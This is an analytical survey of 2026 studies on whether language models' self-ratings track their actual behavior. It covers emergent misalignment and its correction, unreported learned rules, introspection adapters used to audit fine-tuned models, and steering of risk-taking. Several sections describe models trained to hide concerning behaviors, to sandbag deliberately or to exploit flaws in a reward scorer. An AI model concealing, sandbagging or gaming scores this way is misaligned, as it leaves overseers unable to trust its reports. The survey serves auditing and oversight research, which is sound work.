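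Each model rated its own harmfulness in four ways. It chose between the words "harmless" and "harmful", gave a number from 0 to 10, and rated how well a statement described it. For the fourth, indirect rating, the researchers told the model, for example, that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, then checked which language it used. They averaged the four results.

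The table gives all three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. Each cell shows the scores for the original model, the model after harmful training and the model after correction.

| Model and data | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-rating as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, trivia | 0.07 → 0.80 → 0.18 | 0.00 → 1.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.64 → 0.00 |
| Mini, trivia | 0.08 → 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.00 → 0.95 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.26 |
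| Nano, trivia | 0.07 → 0.73 → 0.60 | 0.00 → 0.82 → 0.03 | 0.06 → 0.63 → 0.17 |
| Average, trivia | 0.07 → 0.71 → 0.43 | 0.00 → 0.92 → 0.09 | 0.02 → 0.62 → 0.14 |
| Full, code | 0.07 → 0.41 → 0.17 | 0.00 → 0.10 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.59 → 0.08 |
| Mini, code | 0.08 → 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.00 → 0.27 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.24 → 0.31 |
| Nano, code | 0.07 → 0.21 → 0.23 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.27 → 0.31 |
| Average, code | 0.07 → 0.39 → 0.24 | 0.00 → 0.19 → 0.05 | 0.02 → 0.36 → 0.23 |

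After harmful training, all three measures rose in all six models. The full-size trivia model's self-rating tracked its harmfulness most clearly, rising and then falling with it. The ratings are less useful for comparing models. Of the three harmful code models, mini behaved worst (0.56) but rated itself least harmful (0.24).

### When the rating recovers and the behavior doesn't

After correction, the nano trivia model rated itself at 0.17 and almost never chose the harmful option in the hypothetical scenarios. But its worst responses still averaged 3.38 on the judge's five-point scale, compared with 1.27 for the original model. A developer relying on the self-rating would have concluded that the correction had mostly worked.

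Because harmfulness and self-rating have different units, the fairer comparison is how much of its own rise each measure lost again:

share recovered = (harmful − corrected) / (harmful − original)

In the full-size trivia model, harmfulness recovered by 85% and the self-rating by 100%. In both small models, the self-rating recovered far more than harmfulness did, by about 80% versus 20% in nano and about 56% versus 15% in mini.

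Part of this gap could come from keeping only the worst of ten responses. If a model gives a harmful response to some prompt 30% of the time, the chance of at least one harmful response in ten tries is 97%. Cutting the rate to 10% lowers that chance only to 65%. A self-rating presumably describes what the model usually does, so it could fall sooner than the worst-of-ten score and still be accurate.

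This probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Suppose that nano's harmfulness score is the share of prompts with at least one harmful response in ten, and that every prompt is equally risky. The share of its responses that were harmful would have fallen from about 12% to 9%, a recovery of about 30%, still well short of 80%. This calculation is crude because some prompts are much riskier than others. Only scores for single responses could settle whether the gap is fully explained.

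Vaugrante and colleagues measured each model only once after correction, so it's also uncertain whether the behavior would have recovered later than the self-rating or not at all. Repeated measurements during the corrective training would show whether the behavior eventually recovers too.

#### Why the fall proves less than the rise

Corrective training makes a model behave more like most assistants again, so "I am harmless" becomes both an accurate self-report and the stock answer.

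A model might simply return to the stock answer once corrective training removes whatever had displaced it. In the full-size trivia model, where behavior also recovered, the self-rating would then appear to track behavior. In mini and nano, it would wrongly suggest that the model was no longer harmful. A return to the stock answer therefore explains both results, while tracking explains only the first.

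#### The small code model

Correction didn't make the nano code model less harmful. Its score went from 0.21 to 0.23, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.31). If its self-reports tracked its behavior, they should have stayed about the same.

The result depends on the question. The rating on the scale from harmless to harmful barely changed, going from 0.27 to 0.31. But the average over six traits, including that one, good or evil, and helpful or unhelpful, fell from 0.35 to 0.23. Stated harmful intentions fell from 0.19 to 0.08. The rating from good to evil improved most, from 0.46 to 0.16.

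A developer who asked this model whether it was harmful would have correctly found no improvement, but one who asked whether it was evil would have been reassured. Some of the other changes in its self-ratings may be accurate, since a model that has gone back to writing secure code may really be more helpful, and the harmfulness prompts don't measure helpfulness.

After correction, the mini code model's harmfulness fell from 0.56 to 0.32, but its self-rating rose from 0.24 to 0.31. However, the listed spread of its ratings after correction is exactly zero for all six traits. This would be very unlikely if four question formats had contributed, so the ratings may come from just one. The average self-rating of the code models fell from 0.36 to 0.23 entirely because of the full-size model.

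#### Correction in other experiments

Corrective training often works better than it did for mini and nano. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular aesthetic preferences. Further training lowered its average misalignment from 0.49 to between 0.05 and 0.08, close to the original model's 0.03, even when the new data were only general knowledge questions. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), misalignment was also low after most combinations of harmful and corrective data.

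Whether the correction lasts may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found that a corrected model stayed aligned even when they trained it on harmful financial advice again. But the safe answers in their data were much longer than the harmful ones, and once they matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again.

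A behavioral test can also make a model seem corrected when some misalignment remains. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. Its misalignment rate was about 0.1% on the standard questions, but 0.41% with a system prompt that asked for answers in a code template.

That remainder is small, but the difference was far larger in models trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data. When 20% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% on the standard questions but reached 22.3% with the template. A single self-rating could not describe such a model correctly, because its behavior depends on the format of the request.

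### The correlation across 15 models

Vaugrante and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.79 between harmfulness and self-rating across all 15 models. A Spearman correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, in this case rankings of the models from least to most harmful. The researchers take this as evidence that models can recognize how harmful they are.

But pooling the three stages of training almost guarantees a high correlation. If all original models gave themselves the same low rating, all corrected models a somewhat higher one and all harmful models the highest, regardless of how each model behaved, their ratings would still have a rank correlation of 0.77 with the measured harmfulness of the 15 models.

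The real ratings do barely better than that. They show that harmful training changed the models' self-descriptions and that correction mostly reversed the change. But a developer monitoring models would want to know which of several corrected models is still dangerous, and the pooled correlation doesn't show this.

In the published averages, the correlation between how harmful the models were and how badly they rated themselves is about 0.78 for the six harmful models and 0.41 for the six corrected ones. With so few models, either correlation could be due to chance. Much of the 0.78 also comes from the difference between trivia and code, since the trivia models were mostly worse on both measures. Among the corrected models, the nano trivia model was the most harmful (0.60), but the two small code models gave themselves the worst ratings.

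The 15 models are also not independent, because they come from three original models in the same family, with one trained model for each combination of size, data and stage. The reported p-value of less than 0.001 was calculated as if they were independent, so it overstates the certainty.

### Other reasons for a bad self-rating

The trivia models may have called themselves harmful simply because they had learned from 800 examples to give wrong answers to short questions. If a model would normally answer "harmless", this habit would lead it to answer "harmful". Training on right answers would reverse the habit, so the model's self-rated harmfulness would fall even if its harmful behavior continued.

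Several results fit this explanation. Harmful intentions averaged 0.92 in the trivia models but only 0.19 in the code models. The trivia models' self-ratings were worst when they had to choose between two words and mildest when they gave a number, as expected if a two-option question has one obvious wrong answer and a scale has many. On a moral questionnaire, training on wrong trivia reversed the models' usual answers about care and harm, while training on insecure code hardly changed them.

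Self-rating questions also look more like trivia than like coding tasks. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that models became more harmful on prompts that were closer to their training data in the original model's internal representations. So training on trivia might affect self-ratings more than training on coding tasks does, simply because self-rating questions are also short questions.

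A habit of answering wrongly can't fully explain the higher self-ratings, because the code models' ratings rose as well. A useful control would be to ask the trivia models whether ordinary AI assistants are harmful, since a model that had only learned to give wrong answers should answer yes.

Confusion may also explain some of the rise. A model that answered at random would score 0.5 on average, and the researchers also scored ambiguous answers as 0.5 in two of the formats. The harmful trivia models' self-ratings are not far above that, between 0.59 and 0.64. Random answers can't explain these models' stated intentions, which score between 0.82 and 1.00. But random answering is a serious possibility for the code models, which often produced irrelevant output such as coding instructions. The full-size code model rated itself at 0.59 yet chose the harmful option in only 10% of the scenarios.

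Tagade and colleagues found more direct signs of confusion when they asked models "Who are you?" 100 times after harmful fine-tuning. Most models stopped naming their developer reliably and gave dozens of different self-descriptions. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code was an exception, although its answers also became unstable when the prompt asked for a Python string. On this evidence, harmful training more often disrupts a model's self-description than replaces it with a consistent bad one.

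Vaugrante and colleagues concede that the models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without any introspection. A model that has learned a harmful persona could call itself harmful as part of that persona, without examining its own behavior. The researchers reply that the self-ratings follow separately measured behavior and reverse after correction. But if corrective training removed the persona, the ratings and the behavior would change in the same way, so the reversal doesn't favor introspection over this explanation.

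### Harmful models that choose the harmless description

A follow-up shows that a model can describe itself as safe while behaving harmfully, even if it was never corrected. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of harmful data and used much the same measures. They added a task in which the model reads descriptions of a safe and a harmful AI system and picks the one it resembles more.

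| Training data | Picked the harmful description | Prompts with a harmful response in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| Financial, medical or extreme sports advice | 96–100% | 87–93% |
| Insecure code | 0% | 65% |
| Security advice | 0% | 97% |
| Legal advice | 0% | 92% |

The security and legal models were as harmful as any, yet they always picked the description of the safe system. On the scale from aligned to misaligned, however, the three models in the lower rows rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 before training. By that measure they had partly updated their reports, but the forced choice between two descriptions did not show this change.

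Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division, though less sharply. The models trained on financial, sports and medical advice picked the harmful description 95%, 81% and 76% of the time, and the other three picked the safe one 86% to 99% of the time. Weckauff and colleagues don't know what distinguishes the two groups of data. This makes self-reports hard to use for monitoring, because a developer who doesn't know that training has gone wrong also won't know which group a model belongs to.

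In another task, each model had to recognize its own response next to an invented alternative. The insecure-code model picked its own response 97% of the time when that response was harmless and 14% of the time when it was harmful. The researchers see this as further evidence that the model's behavior and self-description don't match. But one of the two responses was always harmful and the other harmless, so a model that always picked the harmless one would get nearly the same result without recognizing its own response. The task is therefore mostly another version of the choice between two descriptions.

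The models were also poor at predicting individual scores. When they predicted how harmful a judge would rate their answer before they gave it, all of them guessed too high for answers that turned out harmless and too low for harmful ones. Letting them see the answer before guessing helped only a little. Weckauff and colleagues note that any noisy guess drawn toward the middle of the scale would produce this pattern.

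In one experiment, researchers trained models on 600 examples in which an assistant claims to be conscious, and then on harmful advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the harmful advice, but gave harmful responses about as often. When the researchers reversed the training order, both self-rated misalignment and harmfulness fell.

In a preliminary analysis of every model's activations, the direction that best predicted harmful behavior was nearly perpendicular to the one that best predicted the self-rating. This suggests how self-ratings could fail to match behavior, since fine-tuning could move a model along one direction while hardly moving it along the other.

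## Learned rules that a model follows but does not report

Harmful training usually changed how a model rated itself, even if the rating was a poor guide to its behavior. Training on a narrower rule can leave what a model says about itself almost unchanged. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained a model to avoid five common ingredients in cooking. The model learned to leave them out but hardly ever named them when asked what it avoided.

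### Five banned ingredients

The banned ingredients were garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar. Agarwal trained LoRA adapters for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in two ways. For imitation, the model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, a program replaced every banned ingredient with a fixed substitute (such as olive oil for butter), and the model trained on the edited recipes. The prompts never mentioned a rule. For reward training, the model wrote eight recipes for each dish, and each recipe earned

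r = (number of the five ingredients left out) / 5

Training then made the recipes with above-average rewards more likely.

Agarwal asked four questions about each of 100 new dishes. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Question | What the score counts | Original | Imitation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What would you put in this dish? | Answers that leave out all five | 4% | 89.7% | 91.7% |
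| What would a professional chef put in? | Answers that include at least one of the five | 93% | 35.7% | 13.7% |
| What would a chef use that you would avoid? | Banned ingredients named, out of five | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| You were trained to avoid some ingredients. Which would you not use that a chef would? | Answers that name at least one of the five | 65% | 19.0% | 18.7% |

The trained models also followed the rule in full recipes. After imitation, 93.7% of recipes contained none of the five ingredients, compared with 96% after reward training.

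Agarwal concludes that both kinds of training removed some of the original model's ability to report. But the original model had no rule to report. Its score of 0.48 counts statements that it would avoid butter or sugar when nothing had trained it to, so the fall to 0.16 and 0.07 isn't a loss of self-knowledge. The more important finding is that models which had learned to avoid all five ingredients named almost none of them. (A score of five was never realistic, because the question asks only for ingredients that a chef would use in that particular dish.)

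This count can be misleading. Agarwal rewarded a third version of the model for leaving the ingredients out when the question was about its own cooking and for including them when the question was about a chef's. Whenever one reward rose during training, the other fell. The model ended up using the ingredients almost everywhere, and only 3% of its answers about its own cooking left out all five. Yet it named 0.76 avoided ingredients per dish, more than any other version, so it scored highest for reporting a rule it rarely followed.

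### Leaving garlic out and saying so

Agarwal argues that the trained models score low because they fail to list what they avoid, not because they lack access to the rule when they aren't writing a recipe. In a self-prediction test, the model was asked which ingredients it would use, and it correctly predicted whether each of the five would appear in its recipe 87.8% of the time. Guessing only from how often each ingredient appears would be right 77.4% of the time, and the best probe of the model's activations reached 83.8%.

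However, the published rates suggest that these figures don't describe a model that followed the rule. A model that leaves all five ingredients out of 90% of its dishes must leave garlic out of at least 90%. In the self-prediction test, the model left garlic out only 19% of the time, and the rates for the five ingredients imply that the average recipe contained 1.75 of them. These rates look like those of the original model, or of a version that never learned the rule. If so, the 87.8% may only show that Llama can predict what usually goes into a dish.

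The first question in the table is better evidence because it certainly involves the trained models. They said they would use none of the five ingredients about 90% of the time, and their recipes were consistent with this. So the rule does affect what they say about their own recipes.

But a model can answer that question correctly without describing its own behavior. Listing the ingredients for a dish is almost the same task as writing the recipe, so a habit of not producing the word "garlic" keeps garlic out of both and makes the list accurate. To describe the habit, the model would have to produce the word that training suppressed. The same habit can therefore explain both the accurate lists and the missing reports.

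The question about the chef supports this explanation. A model that had learned a rule about its own cooking would still know that chefs use butter, but the trained models usually left the banned ingredients out of the chef's dish too. The effect was stronger after reward training, in which only the absence of the five ingredients counted. Imitation training also covered the rest of each recipe, which may have preserved more of the model's knowledge of cooking.

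Suppression may also explain why models trained to take risks describe themselves better. Training a model to take risks makes the correct word more likely in its self-description, while training it to avoid garlic makes the correct word less likely. Asking "Do you cook with garlic?" would help to test this, since the model could answer yes or no without saying "garlic".

Agarwal tried to restore the reports by adding 20 examples to the imitation data, each a question about the model's own habits with an answer that named all five ingredients. The model still named only 0.16 ingredients per dish. When told that it had been trained to avoid something, it named at least one ingredient 43% of the time instead of 19%, but it also followed the rule less often (78% instead of 90%). The examples made up only about 2% of the data, so a larger number might work. Agarwal meant them as a positive control,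 to show that the test can detect what it is meant to measure. Since the control failed, it's unclear how much a model would have to know about the rule to score well.

All of these results come from one small model, one set of ingredients and one wording of each question.

### One adapter for many fine-tuned models

Agarwal's 20 examples all had the same answer. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, instead used hundreds of models with different behaviors, so that no single answer would fit them all. Their method has three steps:

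1. Fine-tune many copies of an original model M. Each copy gets its own LoRA adapter Δ_i, which implants a known behavior such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling.
2. Attach one further adapter A, the introspection adapter, to each copy in turn. Ask the copy about its unusual characteristics, and train A so that the answer describes the implanted behavior.
3. Attach A to a fine-tuned model that played no part in the training, and ask it the same kinds of questions.

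The second step minimizes

loss(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δ_i + A)]

where x is the question, y is the correct description and E is an average over models and questions. Training changes only A, which is the same for every copy, so any difference between the copies' answers to a question has to come from Δ_i.

Shenoy and colleagues built 682 such models in eight categories, and their main adapter used six of the categories. To reduce invented reports, they added a second round of training. The adapter described held-back models, an AI judge scored the descriptions, and the researchers trained the adapter to prefer the accurate ones.

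The method builds on *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). Their adapter could identify a topic, such as basketball, that a model brought up only after a secret code. Its answers scored 4.76 out of 5, compared with 1.21 for guesses based on asking the fine-tuned model directly. But an adapter trained on hidden topics was almost useless for summarizing news stories that a model had learned, and vice versa. Shenoy and colleagues covered a wider range of behaviors, which they attribute mainly to using larger models.

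The main test of the introspection adapter was AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of concerning behavior, such as covertly promoting one country's interests. The models were also trained not to admit the behavior. An AI agent questions each model and makes ten guesses about its behavior, and it succeeds if any guess is right. On average, the agent succeeded 59% of the time with the introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best tool, and 44% with the best earlier tool that uses a model's internals. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their behavior correctly at least once.

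Both measures are lenient. A model counts among the 50 even if nearly all of its answers are wrong, and the agent can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. The measures show that a correct answer is often among the reports, but a developer would also have to identify which one it is.

Other tests suggest that the adapter is better at revealing what a model does than why. In one, models had learned to comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. The adapter helped to identify the loss of refusals in seven of nine models, but none mentioned the cipher. In another, a model had learned 52 behaviors that exploit flaws in the program used to score its responses. It reported 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it, but never mentioned trying to get a high score.

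The adapter helped larger models more. In the Qwen3 family, the share of correct answers about new behaviors of familiar kinds rose from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion. Without the adapter, that share stayed below 10% at every size, so Agarwal might not have gotten better reports from a somewhat larger model.

Training on more categories of behavior also helped. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, going from one category to seven raised the share of correct answers on familiar kinds of behavior from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the share rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then leveled off.

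### Reports of behavior that isn't there

Introspection adapters also produce many false reports. Shenoy and colleagues write that a model with no implanted behavior, when fitted with the adapter, often claims to have one from the adapter's training data. This is especially common in the original model M. This isn't surprising, since every model in the training data had something to report, so the adapter had little reason to learn the answer "nothing unusual".

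An adapter that made every model report flattery would score perfectly on models that flatter, so the rate of correct descriptions doesn't reveal this problem. A shift test must also ask the same questions of a model without the behavior, with the same adapter attached.

Shenoy and colleagues made a comparison of this kind for sandbagging, or deliberately performing below one's ability. They used two sandbagging models from the UK AI Security Institute that ten earlier detection methods had failed to identify reliably. With the adapter, 33.0% of these models' answers claimed some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. But most of the claims got the details wrong, describing models that fail unless the user gives a password, as in the adapter's training data. The researchers also had no well-behaved model for comparison, and they acknowledge that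 the adapter might be responding to another feature that the sandbagging models share with its training examples.

An adapter's reports also depend on the prior it learned from its training data. When that data included 100 models with harmless roles, such as a safety-focused medical expert, the average rate of correct reports on one group of AuditBench models fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples taught the adapter not to predict harm. A developer could get a more or less alarming report about the same model by changing the adapter's training data.

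### Alignment shifts that nobody implanted

A developer usually wants to know about side effects, but nobody can specify these in advance as correct answers. Yoshida and colleagues therefore collected 213 models that other people had fine-tuned and published for purposes such as answering medical questions or talking like a pirate. They tested each model and its original version on 1,523 safety-related prompts and used the measured shifts in 13 categories as the correct answers. They counted a shift of less than 0.08 on their five-point scale as "unchanged".

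They compared a standard introspection adapter with a new design, the Delta-Aware Introspection Adapter (DAIA). A standard adapter computes its contribution to each layer from the layer's input. DAIA instead takes the outputs of the original weights and of the fine-tuning as separate inputs, so it can respond directly to what the fine-tuning adds.

The researchers trained the adapters on nine categories and held out the other four. The table shows how often each method correctly answered "safer", "unchanged" or "riskier". The first figure in each cell is for Qwen3-14B and the second for Gemma3-12B.

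| Method | New models, familiar categories | Familiar models, new categories | New models, new categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer every time | 64.6% / 53.7% | 43.7% / 45.0% | 48.4% / 51.0% |
| Fine-tuned model without an adapter | 12.9% / 29.4% | 26.7% / 23.2% | 22.3% / 31.8% |
| Probe of the model's activations | 66.4% / 50.9% | 64.8% / 64.7% | 45.0% / 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% / 52.7% | 62.1% / 60.9% | 47.0% / 43.6% |
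| DAIA | 72.6% / 60.6% | 66.9% / 61.2% | 56.3% / 51.9% |

The last column is the closest to a test on a new model with a problem the adapter was not trained to report. In that column, the standard adapter scored lower than always giving the most common answer would. DAIA beat that baseline by about 8 points for Qwen but only 1 for Gemma. On a score that weights the three answers equally, DAIA got 26.3 for Gemma, below the 31.3 expected from random guessing, so it was probably giving the same answer most of the time. The test also used only 12 new models for Qwen and 9 for Gemma.

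The results in the middle column look better, but the adapters had already been trained on those models. A model that became riskier in nine categories may well have become riskier in the other four, and an adapter that identified the model could predict that.

The low scores without an adapter prove little, because the scoring program accepted only fixed phrases such as "slightly riskier" or "largely unchanged", which an untrained model has no particular reason to use. Yoshida and colleagues also had the models write reports of 200 to 300 words, which an AI judge compared with reports based on the actual responses. Both adapters improved on the model alone in every test, though reports on new categories remained the weakest. These longer reports are better evidence that the adapters improve self-reports.

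### Self-knowledge or an outside reader

Shenoy and colleagues believe that their adapter brings out an ability that models already have. Their best evidence is how little training it takes. In Qwen3-14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer multiplied the rate of correct reports by 2.38, and a rank-1 adapter at a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. A fixed vector can hold very little information about how to decode hundreds of behaviors, so the model must already produce much of what is needed for the reports.

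The adapter also works, though less well, on behaviors the model already had when the adapter was trained. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on top of two AuditBench models without teaching them to report those models' own hidden behaviors. The models then described these behaviors in 8% and 10% of their answers, up from zero. When the researchers instead added the same behaviors after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%. The adapter evidently does more than detect differences between a fine-tuned model and its original, although such a difference makes a behavior easier to report.

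On the other view, the adapter is an outside reader that has learned to translate weights into descriptions. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, treat it explicitly as a function whose input is a set of fine-tuned weights. They found that a standard adapter quickly memorizes its training models, and that it does worse on models whose fine-tuning used a different learning rate or number of passes through the data. To counter this, they also trained it on mixtures of two fine-tuned models,

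θ_mix = λθ_1 + (1 − λ)θ_2

with a target that covers both behaviors. Here θ_1 and θ_2 are the two models' weights, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. The mixtures raised the rate of correct reports on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. If the adapter only prompted a model to say what it already knew, the details of the fine-tuning would presumably matter less.

A network can learn to find hidden behavior in another network's weights. Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights of other networks. For one type of attack, its answers ranked a network with a hidden trigger above a clean one 93% of the time, although its training included no networks with such triggers. But those networks had only about 2,000 parameters, and Kabra and colleagues don't know whether the method can work on networks of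 realistic size.

An introspection adapter runs inside the fine-tuned model and works with its activations rather than reading raw weights in this way. Those activations can contain information about a behavior without representing it as the model's own. For example, if a model brings up tidal pools in every conversation, the adapter might learn to name whatever topic is unusually active. Singh and colleagues point out that one state can vary with another without being about it. They also warn that fine-tuning may give a model a mechanism for one task rather than reveal a general capacity. That warning applies more to Goel and colleagues' adapters, which failed outside their own task, than to Shenoy and colleagues' adapter.

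*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) compares AuditBench models that learned not to confess by imitating denials with those that learned through KTO, which uses examples marked as good or bad. A separate tool that describes activations in words helped investigators much more with the models that imitated denials. Those models may be more aware of their behavior, or the behavior may only be more strongly represented in their activations.

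Yoshida and colleagues' results fit the outside-reader view fairly well. DAIA, which has more direct access to what the fine-tuning adds, usually did better than the standard adapter. When the researchers swapped the fine-tuning's contribution between models that had shifted in opposite directions, DAIA's answer moved toward what was true of the other model. The effect was smaller with the standard adapter and sometimes went the wrong way. Their probe, which can't describe itself, rivaled the standard adapter at predicting the direction of a shift. They concede that these predictions alone show no clear practical advantage for introspection training.

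The abstract of the conference version by Shenoy and colleagues says that the adapter produces "faithful introspection", but their preprint leaves open whether this meets Binder and colleagues' definition of introspection. An experimenter could test this by training a separate copy of the original model, on the same examples as the adapter, to describe fine-tuned models from their activations. If the copy did equally well, the adapter's success would not require self-knowledge.

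## Steering activations and its separate effects on behavior and report

Unlike fine-tuning, steering gives a model no training examples from which it could infer its new behavior. Experimenters can also add the same vector while the model plays a game and while it fills in a questionnaire, to test whether the vector affects both what the model does and what it reports.

In October 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues steered activations related to risk-taking. Most of their steering directions changed either behavior or self-reports but not both, depending on the examples used to build them. This is hard to reconcile with earlier experiments in which training appeared to change both.

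### Building a direction and matching the dose

Kocielnik and colleagues built most of their directions from contrasting examples. In one of their methods, a risk-seeking prompt tells the model to act like someone who goes skydiving without hesitation, and its counterpart describes someone who avoids dangerous sports. They then follow these steps for each layer:

1. Run the model on neutral texts under both kinds of prompt, and record its activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of the input.
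2. Subtract the average activation under the risk-averse prompts from the average under the risk-seeking prompts.
3. Divide the resulting vector by its length to get a direction u of length 1.
4. Measure how much the model's activations normally vary along u. Call this standard deviation σ.
5. While the model answers, add the direction to each activation h in a band of middle layers:

h′ = h + ασu

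The main experiments set the dose α to 1, so steering shifts the model's activations by one standard deviation (σ) of their normal variation along u. The researchers measure σ separately for each game and questionnaire because activations vary by different amounts in different settings. The shift is therefore the same number of standard deviations in every setting, but the added vector may be longer in some settings than in others.

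A mismatch between report and behavior is harder to interpret when it is measured with two different prompts than with steering. Suppose a model rates itself as cautious in a questionnaire but gambles freely in a game. It may compute the rating and the choice from different internal information, or use the same information differently. But the questionnaire and the game may also just put the model in different states. Steering applies the same intervention in both settings, and the conversation contains no text about caution for the model to repeat.

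Steering holds the added vector fixed, but the activations it is added to can still differ a great deal from one prompt to another. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) measured the activations of eight models during conversations, along directions for qualities such as happiness. Asking for a self-rating shifted these measurements by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the same point after an ordinary message. Asking about the length of the last response shifted them just as much.

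### Two games and two questionnaires

Kocielnik and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Ministral-3-8B and tested them on two games. In the Columbia Card Task, the model is told how many of 32 face-down cards are losing cards, and it states in advance how many cards it would turn over. Every other card earns points, but a losing card ends the round with a large penalty. In the second game, the model states how many times it would pump a balloon. Each pump earns money until the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

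The researchers didn't sample these answers. They read the probability of each possible number k and computed

risk-taking = log P(k > k_max/2) − log P(k ≤ k_max/2)

where k_max is the largest number allowed. This measure works less well for the balloon, because the models put only about 4% of their probability on a bare number as the next output.

One questionnaire is a personality inventory of 44 statements, such as "is talkative", none of which mentions risk. The researchers combined its scores using a profile from research on people, in which risk-takers tend to be more outgoing and open and less conscientious, agreeable and anxious. The other questionnaire, DOSPERT, asks how likely the respondent would be to do 30 risky things, including bungee jumping and betting a day's income on a horse race.

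The nine ways of building a direction fall into four families:

- Risk descriptions (three methods) describe a person who seeks or avoids risk and don't mention the games.
- Personality profiles (two methods) use traits such as "outgoing" or "disorganized" and don't mention risk.
- Task instructions (two methods) tell the model to play boldly or cautiously, for example by flipping as many cards as possible.
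- Own choices (two methods) use no descriptions. The researchers contrasted the model's activations on game boards where it would turn over many cards with those on boards where it would turn over few.

### What each direction moved

The table gives median effects, measured as before in standard deviations of the random directions' effects. An effect again counts only if it exceeds 3.5 standard deviations. Each case is one method in one model on one game.

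| Source of the direction | Cases where behavior moved | Median effect on behavior | Median effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk descriptions | 0 of 24 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Personality profiles | 0 of 16 | 0.4 | 8.9 |
| Task instructions | 11 of 16 | 6.2 | 6.9 on personality, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| Own choices | 16 of 16 | 42.1 | 1.8 |

#### Trait descriptions

Steering with directions from risk descriptions and personality profiles changed self-reports in 31 of 40 cases and behavior in none. Steering up to eight times stronger produced a few isolated effects on behavior, but some of these made the model more cautious. Weak steering doesn't explain the result, because the same texts typically had a much stronger effect as system prompts, and behavior still accounted for only about 15% of the combined change.

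Steering a model along a direction can change its self-rating without the model drawing on any information about its behavior. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* gives the example of a model steered toward saying "love". When asked what it is thinking about, the model may answer "love" only because steering has made that word likely. Similarly, steering with a direction built from descriptions of bold people may make the model agree with statements that describe bold people.

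For one personality profile, the wording overlapped with the personality questionnaire about as much as text the researchers had taken from the questionnaire itself. Shared wording probably doesn't fully explain the effect on self-reports, because about two-thirds of that effect remained after the researchers removed directions they had built for agreeing with questionnaire items and for other surface features.

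#### Own choices

Steering with directions built from the model's own choices changed behavior in all 16 cases but had only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. This may not show that self-reports lag behind behavior, because the directions may have little to do with a general taste for risk. When applied to the other game, they kept only 7% of their effect. For example, one direction built from balloon choices changed the balloon measure by 1.63 and the card measure by only 0.03.

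The boards on which a model turns over many cards presumably tend to be less dangerous. The direction might therefore make any board seem safer, or just raise the number the model names. Either effect could make the model turn over more cards without making it call itself more willing to go bungee jumping. The questionnaires didn't cover the behavior that changed, so the lack of change in self-reports is weak evidence that the model misdescribes itself.

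A direction fitted to a model's choices can be much more general than one built from a single card game. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had models choose between pairs of tasks drawn from thousands of requests about mathematics, coding, fiction and other topics. They fitted a direction that predicted how much a model favored each task, and its predictions correlated at 0.83 with Gemma-3-27B's preferences on topics left out of the fitting. When they added the direction to the activations on one task's text and subtracted it from those on the other's, the chance that Gemma chose the first task rose to about 99%. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1%. Steering with a direction this broad would better test whether self-reports follow choices.

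### Removing the surface cues

Task instructions seemed to be the exception, since they shifted behavior in 11 of 16 cases and self-reports in 24 of 32. But flipping as many cards as possible means choosing a large number as well as taking a risk. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore built 12 directions for surface features. One of these, built from "Always turn over many cards" and its opposite, with no mention of risk, shifted behavior in the card game more than the instruction to take maximum risks did.

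To remove the surface features from a steering vector x, the researchers computed

x′ = x − Σ (x · q_i) q_i

where the q_i are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that together span the 12 directions. Each term subtracts the part of x that points along one q_i. The task-instruction directions then kept 32% of their effect on behavior (95% confidence interval 18% to 47%), while the own-choice directions kept 74%. What remained of the task instructions' effect on behavior was too small to count at any dose. Their effect on self-reports mostly survived.

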